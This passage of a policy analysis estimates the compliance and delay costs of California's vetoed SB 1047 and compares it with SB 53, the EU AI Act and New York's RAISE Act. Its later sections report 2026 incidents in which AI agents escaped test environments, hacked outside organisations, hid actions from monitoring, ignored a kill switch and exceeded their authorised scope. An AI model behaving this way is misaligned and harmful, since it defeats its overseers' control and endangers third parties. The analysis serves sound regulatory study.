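The closest official figure comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, which used the same compute thresholds as SB 1047 for training runs and computing clusters. Companies above either threshold would have had to notify the department every quarter, then answer questions about their plans, security and red-team results within 30 days. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) estimates that this would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, but gives no cost in dollars. It estimates that "between zero and 15" companies are above the thresholds.

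Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours is 333 hours each, and among five it is 1,000. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), filed by a technology trade association, objects that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work but gives no alternative figure. The rule only required companies to report, so it is a guide to the cost of SB 1047's statements and incident reports, but not of its tests or security.

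In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed for the Commerce rule. ChatGPT answered 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He concluded that official figures are probably too low, but ChatGPT's answer was below the official 333 hours, and no chatbot has experience of doing this work. He also quotes the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company, who put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company a year. For 333 hours of work, that would be $1,700 to $2,450 an hour, so she must have assumed far more hours. Official estimates can be far off too. Rinehart cites a federal review of 200 paperwork estimates that found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

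The cost of compliance depends as much on the hourly wage as on the hours. California's economists estimated that a privacy risk assessment under another state law would take a business 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Rinehart used a consultant's rate of $148 an hour for the same 120 hours and got $17,760.

The most detailed European estimate for large models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the toughest version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed five extra staff for three months of internal testing, rising to 5.3 months at 10^26. It also assumed that outside evaluators would charge $3,000 a day, that a 10^26 model would have a 90 per cent chance of failing its first evaluation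 and needing a second, and that documentation and quality management would cost a flat €360,000. The total for a 10^26 model is about €1.4 million, or $1.5 million at the exchange rate the analysis uses.

The Future Society calls this negligible, at 0.07 per cent of the investment in the model. But that investment is nearly €2 billion because it includes the full price of the chips, without subtracting what they are worth afterwards. On the same basis GPT-4 cost €457 million, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses Epoch AI's figure of $41 million for GPT-4's training run. SB 1047 priced compute at rental rates, which is much closer to the second approach. The same $1.5 million is 1.5 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run. The Future Society's analysis also leaves out security, the largest cost under SB 1047.

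In an earlier European dispute over compliance costs, Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation counted the cost of a quality management system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). European Commission staff left it out because most companies making AI systems already had one. Both could be right about different companies, so an estimate for SB 1047 has to distinguish developers that already did what the bill required from those that didn't.

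No known study has estimated the cost of complying with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged that big companies should not have much trouble with the code's rules for the riskiest models, with one exception. This is an informed opinion about an early draft, with no figures.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act resembled SB 1047 more closely and included audits, a safety protocol and a ban on unreasonable risk. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) again asked chatbots for estimates and reported 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified chatbot answer posted online, allots 400 to 600 of the first year's hours to the safety protocol.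 Anthropic's leaders spent months on their company's protocol, which suggests thousands of hours. These estimates also describe a version of the act that never took effect. The version signed in March 2026 is closer to California's SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California's official analyses, such as the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis of SB 53 (2025), focus on costs to the state and include little about costs to companies. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) called the effect of a proposed AI commission on companies uncertain, but it described a charge that SB 1047 did not include. The commission could collect up to 0.5 per cent of each company's Californian revenue a year, or up to $10 million for a company earning $2 billion in the state.

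### The formula and its inputs

For each duty under the bill that the California Legislature passed:

incremental cost = (staff hours × hourly cost + outside fees) × share not already done

The low hourly costs come from public figures. CBO (2024), the office that estimates the cost of bills for Congress, estimated that one employee at NIST, the federal standards institute, would cost $270,000 in 2025, or $135 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. For senior staff and researchers, the low figure is $230 an hour, based on a salary of about $460,000 a year for the best-paid red-team job that The Future Society found advertised at Anthropic in 2023. That salary excludes shares and overheads, so the true cost is probably higher. The high figures are $250 and $500 an hour, based on the $500,000 and $1 million a year assumed in earlier sections.

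The next table gives the full first-year cost for a company with one covered model and 1,000 employees, 500 of them researchers. The total covers every duty, including the audit, as if all were already in force.

| Duty | General staff, hours | Senior staff, hours | Fees and computing | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the safety protocol | None | 5,000 | None | $1.2–2.5 million |
| Permanent compliance team | 8,000 | None | None | $1.1–2.0 million |
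| Security | 100,000–200,000 | 10,000 | None | $15.8–55.0 million |
| Shutdown, test records and tracing | 10,300 | None | None | $1.4–2.6 million |
| Risk tests | 7,000 | 2,000 | $1 million | $2.4–3.8 million |
| Filters and monitoring | 10,000 | None | $10 million | $11.4–12.5 million |
| Audit, legal review and officer's statement | None | 1,500 | $1.2–4.9 million | $1.6–5.7 million |
| Employee complaints and incident reports | 2,600 | 300 | $0.2 million | $0.6–1.0 million |

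Nearly all of these hours and fees come from the staffing assumptions in earlier sections. The senior hours under security are the time researchers lose to locked-down tools. The compliance team of four also does the routine work for the audit and the officer's statement, so that work appears only once. The only new assumption is that ten engineers spend six months building filters against dangerous requests. The $10 million is the earlier figure for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and the auditor's fee ranges from $0.3 million to $4 million.

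### Three developers

The bill's campaign site, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, repeated the supporters' point that many leading developers already did similar work. That point doesn't include a percentage, so the shares below are judgements about how much of each duty a developer still had to do.

The mature developer resembles Anthropic in September 2024, with a published framework, a named officer and most of its security controls in place. The developer with a partial framework tests its models and has promised a safety policy but not finished it. It has about half to three-quarters of the security staff it needs. The new entrant has 200 employees, half of them researchers. It needs 20 to 40 security staff, which is a lot for its size, because much of the work is the same for a company of any size. Its internal monitoring costs $1 million. The estimate uses the large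 company's figures for its other full costs, which probably overstates them.

| Share not already done | Mature framework | Partial framework | New entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the safety protocol | 10–25% | 50–75% | 25–100% |
| Permanent compliance team | 25–75% | 50–100% | 100% |
| Security | 5–25% | 25–50% | 50–100% |
| Shutdown, test records and tracing | 50–100% | 75–100% | 100% |
| Risk tests | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% |
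| Filters and monitoring | 0–50% | 25–75% | 50–100% |
| Audit, legal review and officer's statement | 75–100% | 75–100% | 100% |
| Employee complaints and incident reports | 50–100% | 50–100% | 100% |
| Incremental cost, first year | $4–33 million | $12–53 million | $11–42 million |
| Cost of one training run | $500 million | $500 million | $100 million |
| Incremental cost as share of the run | 0.8–7% | 2–11% | 11–42% |

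Each low total uses the low estimates of wages, hours and the share of work still to be done, and each high total uses the high estimates. For example, the partial developer's high figure for security starts from 200,000 hours at $250 and 10,000 hours at $500, which comes to $55 million. Half of that work is still to be done, so the law adds $27.5 million.

Security and monitoring account for $20 million of the mature developer's $33 million. Without them, the developer would pay $3 million to $13 million, which is still at least twice The Future Society's estimate. Most of the difference comes from lawyers, the compliance team and the engineering work to trace a model's actions.

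The supporters' argument about cost is therefore fairly strong for the largest laboratories. It is weaker for the newcomer, whose compliance costs would have been 11 per cent of the cost of a training run even on the low estimate. These figures give some support to trade groups' complaint that the bill favoured established companies.

But the 42 per cent figure is hard to believe. It implies about 64 people working full-time on compliance, nearly a third of the company. The bill mostly required reasonable care, and a company that size would have looked for a cheaper way to provide it, such as renting a secure cluster from a cloud provider instead of building its own defences. Comparing the cost with that of one training run also overstates the burden, since a company that spends $100 million on computing spends heavily on staff too. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier,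 Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that staff had cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

A newcomer could also have avoided the compliance cost by spending slightly less on training. A developer planning a $105 million run could have cut it by about 5 per cent, dropped below the threshold and saved at least $11 million in compliance. The law would still have made its model perform slightly worse, but that loss would have been much smaller than the cost of complying. Only developers who wanted to spend well over $100 million on training would have had to pay the full amount, and it would have been a smaller share of their training cost.

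Costs would have fallen somewhat after the first year, because a developer writes its first protocol and builds its logging systems only once. The new entrant's second year would have cost about $8 million to $34 million if it trained one covered model a year. It would still have had to pay for security staff and monitoring every year, so the drop is smaller than the one the chatbots predicted for the RAISE Act.

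Large laboratories may train several covered models a year, especially if a big reinforcement-learning upgrade counts as a new model. For the mature developer, each extra model would add roughly $1 million to $3 million for tests, lawyers and another statement from an officer. The developer would not need another audit or a second security team.

### The inputs that matter most

The table takes the partial developer's high estimate of $53 million and changes one input at a time.

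| Change | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Low wages instead of high | $18.6 million |
| A quarter of security still to do, instead of half | $13.8 million |
| A full security team of 50 people instead of 100 | $12.5 million |
| A quarter of filters and monitoring still to do, instead of three-quarters | $6.3 million |
| An auditor's fee of $0.3 million instead of $4 million | $3.7 million |
| Half the protocol still to write, instead of three-quarters | $0.6 million |

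Most of the wage effect also comes through security, which accounts for three-quarters of the extra staff hours. A large error in the cost of either audits or safety plans, the main subjects of the public debate, would change the total by less than a tenth. The total depends much more on whether a court would expect 50 or 100 people to guard the weights, which the bill doesn't specify.

*Automated Compliance* (2026) argues that AI progress will make certain compliance tasks cheaper, and suggests that legislators could make a rule take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with it. Automation would help with drafting, record-keeping and checking that staff had followed procedures. If it eliminated all the work of writing the protocol and running the compliance team, the partial developer's high estimate would fall by about $4 million. It would save less on rules that require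 physical security or computing power to monitor other models.

### The cost of a week's delay

For each gating duty:

added delay = time the gating duty takes − slack in the schedule, or zero if the slack is larger

Suppose a company needs 12 weeks to write its protocol, and its engineers need 10 weeks to prepare the training run at the same time. The law delays the run by two weeks. If the engineers need 14 weeks, the law causes no delay.

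What a week costs depends on what has to wait.

| What is delayed | Assumption | Cost of one week |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a $500 million training run | Run lasts 13 weeks and the chips stand idle | $38 million |
| Start of a $100 million training run | The same | $8 million |
| Internal use of a new model | 500 researchers, 10 to 100 per cent more productive with it | $1–10 million |
| Release of a model that adds $1 billion a year in revenue | Half of the revenue is profit | $10 million |
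| Release of a model that adds $5 billion a year in revenue | The same | $48 million |

These figures are closer to upper limits than to forecasts. A company with idle chips can use them to serve customers or run experiments, and one that rents its chips may be able to start the contract later. Delaying a release by a week loses the company a week's profit only if the next model still arrives on its original date. If every later model also slips by a week, the company earns the money later and loses mainly the interest, unless a competitor takes its customers in the meantime.

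Even so, one idle week before a $500 million training run costs more than the mature developer's entire high estimate. Even a 10 per cent chance of a four-week delay has an expected cost of about $15 million, nearly four times the same developer's low estimate for everything else.

Companies would have known this and spent money to save time. Hiring twice as many lawyers for a legal review costs $640,000, but it saves about $5 million in idle chips if it lets a large run start one day sooner. A well-funded developer would therefore have spent more on compliance than it had to, and been delayed less often. The new entrant would have had less money to spend this way and more work to finish before it could start a run. If its chips had sat idle for eight weeks while it waited for its security controls, the delay would have cost $62 million, more than the high estimate for all of its compliance.

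The expected delay for the mature developer is close to zero, because it could have done the required work alongside its other preparations. Delay could have been the bill's largest cost, but it was also one of the less likely costs for the companies that trained most of the largest models.

### Costs outside the estimate

The calculation assumes that developers know what the law requires and do it. It includes the cost of a legal review before release, but not the cost of cancelling a release on lawyers' advice. If uncertainty about "unreasonable risk" delayed a model by four weeks, and the model would have added $1 billion a year in revenue, the company would lose up to $38 million in profit. A decision not to publish a model's weights might do little harm to the developer but a lot to outside researchers, and the totals exclude both. They also exclude penalties and damages, since a company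 that complies should rarely have to pay them.

Management attention is also hard to price. The estimate values senior staff time at up to $500 an hour, which is fair for their labour but poorly reflects the value of the decisions a chief executive would otherwise have made that month. A small company has fewer people who can make such decisions, so the same distraction would probably have harmed it more.

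The estimate also assumes that the 2024 thresholds stay fixed. The $100 million floor would have risen only with inflation, while Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. A company that spent $20 million on a model and kept up with that trend would pass $100 million within two years. The same growth would make compliance costs smaller relative to the leading developers' training costs. If the largest runs cost more than $1 billion by 2027, as Cottier and colleagues project, the mature developer's $33 million would be about 3 per cent of one run, unless meeting the standard of reasonable care also became more expensive.

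## What comparable laws did to training and release schedules

California, New York and the European Union have since adopted lighter rules for many of the same companies. The Californian and European rules have been in force long enough to affect a launch, but no developer is known to have blamed either for delaying a frontier model. The companies themselves decided on the stoppages of 2026, in most cases after AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems.

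### Which duties the later laws share

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework of their own design. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the test of training cost. It also counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards the total, which SB 1047 left unclear. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they don't cover a newcomer with an expensive model and few customers.

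The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The duties on developers of such models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

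New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot yet have changed any company's training or release schedule. Its final version uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the legislature dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts contained.

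| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU duties and code | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | August 2025 | January 2027 |
| Written safety plan | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security for weights | Reasonable protections, including against states | Company describes its own practices and must follow them | Adequate protection | As SB 53 |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No, but the Commission can order a recall | No |
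| Risk assessment before internal use | Yes | No, but regular summaries to the state | Partly | No, but regular summaries to the state |
| Risk assessment before release | Yes | As the company's framework provides | Yes | As the company's framework provides |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Signatories release only if they judge the risk acceptable | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No, but outside evaluators, with exceptions | No |
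| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, mainly for safety staff | Yes, under separate EU law | No |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million |

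SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. It lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework even if nobody is hurt. SB 1047 would have allowed fines for breaking its safety duties only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

New York will also be more intrusive than the table shows. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's financial regulator, which currently wants their internal-use summaries every quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office will review their frameworks with help from a new Binghamton University research centre, which has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office is closer to the Frontier Model Division in SB 1047's early drafts than to anything in the enrolled text, though neither source mentions a power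 to delay releases.

### What a developer must finish before a release

The only document SB 53 requires for a launch is a transparency report. A large developer must publish it, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results, before or when it deploys a new model. A system card can serve as the report, and the leading laboratories were already publishing those. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so employees can use a new model before the report exists.

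The framework has to cover ten topics, but the company decides what to promise on each. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A company could therefore comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required a developer's protocol to set out protections that met a standard of reasonable care.

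The legislature did not expect SB 53 to create much new work for the major developers. It found that they had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, and that the problem was inconsistent reporting by some of them.

The European duties are the better test of whether such laws delay releases. They require model evaluations, and signatories of the code also promise not to proceed with a model unless they themselves judge its systemic risk acceptable. No official has to approve a launch. Under the code, a developer acting in good faith can send the Commission an interim report and the full one up to 15 business days later, so an unfinished report need not delay a release.

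### Compliance and an alleged violation

No developer is known to have published what it spent on complying with SB 53 or the European code. The best indication is that OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter after the Hugging Face attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. A company that found SB 53 expensive or slow would be unlikely to ask for more of it. But OpenAI was already building such monitoring, so the amendment would have cost its rivals more. Engadget also writes that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but it must mean SB 1047, because Wiener did not introduce SB 53 until 2025.

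The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as a "High" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that the company had not implemented them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

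The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording of its framework before releasing the model. That would have taken very little time, since SB 53 lets a company change its framework and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Instead, OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine under SB 53 has become public.

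The incentives favoured releasing the model. By the previous section's estimate, a week's delay to a model that adds $1 billion a year in revenue costs about $10 million, ten times the maximum fine for one violation. SB 1047 would not have allowed a fine for this alleged breach, because nobody claimed the model had caused harm or an imminent threat. But the Attorney General could have sought an injunction, and the ambiguous wording would itself have been a problem, because SB 1047 would have required that an outsider could readily check compliance.

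### Releases that companies said a law had delayed

European law has delayed AI products, but the well-known cases involve privacy and competition laws. Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the EU in June 2023 after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, and launched it there a month later. In June 2024, Meta delayed its AI assistant in Europe after the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts. The assistant launched there in March 2025. Apple also withheld its Apple Intelligence features from the EU in June 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms.

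Meta's July 2024 decision to withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models from the EU is more relevant because it concerned open weights. The company blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Axios reported at the time that Meta objected to privacy rules on training data, though people often cite the decision as an effect of the AI Act.

All four decisions came before the duties for general-purpose models began. They affected where a company offered a product, not when it trained a model, and customers elsewhere got most of these products on schedule. They do support the argument against SB 1047 that a developer facing an uncertain rule will sometimes withhold a product for months. Meta did so with published weights, the kind of release for which SB 1047's duties were hardest to meet. But a company can leave Europe out of a launch much more easily than a Californian developer can leave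 out California, where SB 1047 would also have covered its training and internal use.

The release of GPT-5 is limited evidence on whether companies tried to avoid the European duties. A model on the EU market by 2 August 2025 had two more years to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late to qualify. If OpenAI had expected the duties to be onerous, it would have had good reason to launch a week earlier. The model may not have been ready, but OpenAI did not rush the release to meet the deadline.

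### Releases and capabilities before and after the laws

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table lists selected scores from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), along with other frontier releases and the dates of the laws.

| Date | Model or law | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 |
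| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin | |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | |
| 2 August 2026 | EU duties become enforceable | |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |

The best score rose by about 9.5 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, 11.5 between o1 and GPT-5, and 15.8 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. These rates depend heavily on which models are compared, and Epoch's own trend line has risen by a steady 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. Progress did not slow by either measure once the laws applied. METR also found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025, which is almost exactly the period since Newsom signed SB 53.

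The index is too coarse to show a delay of the length that SB 1047 might plausibly have caused, so it can't rule out that laws like these slow developers. Suppose the laws delayed GPT-6 Astra by three weeks. Without them, the last rate would have been 16.7 points a year instead of 15.8, which is about the same as the difference between Epoch's own estimates of the trend. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks that summer, and that pause can't be detected in the table either.

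Over the same period, training budgets kept growing and AI systems took over much of the work of building their successors, which could have hidden a small slowdown caused by regulation. The laws also required little that the leading laboratories were not already doing, so the record is mainly evidence of how light requirements affect companies that already meet most of them. It can't show how SB 1047's requirement to assess a model before using it internally would have affected a laboratory that tests late, because neither California nor the EU has imposed that rule in the same form.

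### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the stoppages that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed or the press reported.

| What stopped | When | For how long | Reason or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet | After the July attack | Lifted case by case | Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | The same attack, and early signs that Astra was a "Critical" cyber risk |
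| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Not disclosed | To gather evidence that models and safeguards behaved as intended |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks for the training environments | Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
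| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI used the two weeks in August to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. According to Help Net Security, the company acknowledged "significant costs and delays to frontier research". Its own new security standards caused the delays. Many Astra workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments when OpenAI announced the pause.

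The September pause began when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI gave the fairly modest assurance that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

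Outsiders found weaknesses too. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

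Anthropic described its own stoppages in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing the break-ins. It gave less detail than OpenAI did about how long the stoppages lasted.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only planned release that a company is known to have dropped. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported this on 28 September, during OpenAI's second pause.

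OpenAI's two reinforcement learning pauses with known dates total 25 days. If the chips for a $500 million training run had sat idle for that time, the cost would have been about $137 million, four times the previous section's high estimate of what SB 1047 would have cost a mature developer in its first year. The real cost was probably lower, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work, but the company accepted the delay without a legal order.

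Fear of the law may still have contributed to OpenAI's August pause. Negligence law already applied, and any lawyer would have worried about a second break-in after the first. But OpenAI announced the pause before California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, so the pause was not a response to that announcement.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 18 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first state suit over the cyberattacks. According to press accounts, the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection statute, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. None of these accounts mentions SB 53.

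SB 53 is a poor fit for the attack. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth, as in Illinois, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Bonta could argue that the agents did that, but OpenAI would reply that breaking out of controls is different from deceiving a developer.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered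 the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. No court had ruled on these claims as of mid-November.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, any profits from the misconduct, and a court order. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could also count misleading statements separately, which could make the total much larger. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation involving a model with a $500 million training run would have been $50 million.

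The court order California seeks against OpenAI could matter more than the money. It would force the company to monitor its agents and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If Bonta wins, existing law will have imposed duties close to SB 1047's, but on one company and after the incident. Florida's attorney general went further and sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from doing frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

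### Whether SB 1047 would have stopped work earlier

If SB 1047 had been in force in 2026, it would very likely have covered the models involved, though this is unconfirmed. In that case, any legal reason to stop the work in July would have had to come from the duties that began before training, because the bill exempted reasonable evaluation from its ban and from the duties that applied before a model's use.

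The cybersecurity duty was a poor match because it was mainly about keeping people from stealing, misusing or altering a model, while OpenAI's model attacked other people. The catch-all duty to take reasonable care over other measures against unreasonable risks fits better. It could plausibly require secure test environments, since a company testing models' ability to hack should expect them to try to hack their way out. But OpenAI believed its environment was isolated, and nobody would have checked that before the test.

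An audit might have found the weakness, since METR and Redwood's pilot suggests that outsiders with good access can discover such flaws. But SB 1047 would have entitled auditors to see documents, not the systems themselves, and a first audit starting in autumn 2026 would have come too late.

OpenAI would have had to follow the shutdown conditions in its own protocol as written, and these could have forced it to stop earlier. A condition such as "an agent reaches the internet without permission" would have halted work at the first incident OpenAI noticed. But a company that lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing is unlikely to have written a rule that shut everything down each time. It would have chosen a more serious trigger, such as an attack on an outside organisation. Even that rule would not have stopped work in June, when the agents accessed Australian government data,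 because OpenAI did not learn of the access until August. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 explicitly requires a developer to monitor its models during training, a gap that OpenAI now wants California to close.

After 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, SB 1047 would mostly have required what the company did voluntarily. Running the same tests in the same environments would have been hard to defend as reasonable care, and OpenAI stopped much of that work anyway. The law would have made a difference to a developer that wanted to carry on. In September, OpenAI decided for itself that 11 days were enough before work resumed. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General a say in that decision, since he could have gone to court if the repairs looked inadequate.

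The duty to be able to shut a model down promptly could have mattered more in September. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent behind that pause failed to respond when staff activated a "kill switch", although OpenAI said it had contained the incident. If the report is accurate, OpenAI would probably have breached the duty, and a company preparing for an audit would have had a strong reason to test the switch beforehand. Newsom, who vetoed that requirement, signed an executive order in 2026 calling for research into a kill switch for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

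The bill would have required roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was to shelve its public release. The model strayed outside its authorised scope and was probably at least as capable at hacking as its predecessor, so it would have posed an unreasonable risk unless its safeguards held it back. Releasing it would very likely have been unlawful. The ban also covered internal use, so OpenAI would have had to go further and stop employees from using the model for practical work, or heavily restrict that use.

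Under SB 1047, the state would also have learned more, and sooner. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, two days before a 72-hour report would have been due, so the reporting duty would have added little in that case. It could have added more about OpenAI's other security incidents. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company on 30 September as part of a wider inquiry into its security incidents, and complained in November that it still had not answered detailed questions. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would have had three days to report any incident that met the bill's definition, and Bonta could have obtained its full safety protocol on request. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the lawsuit could produce a fuller account through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. That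 depends on the case not settling first.
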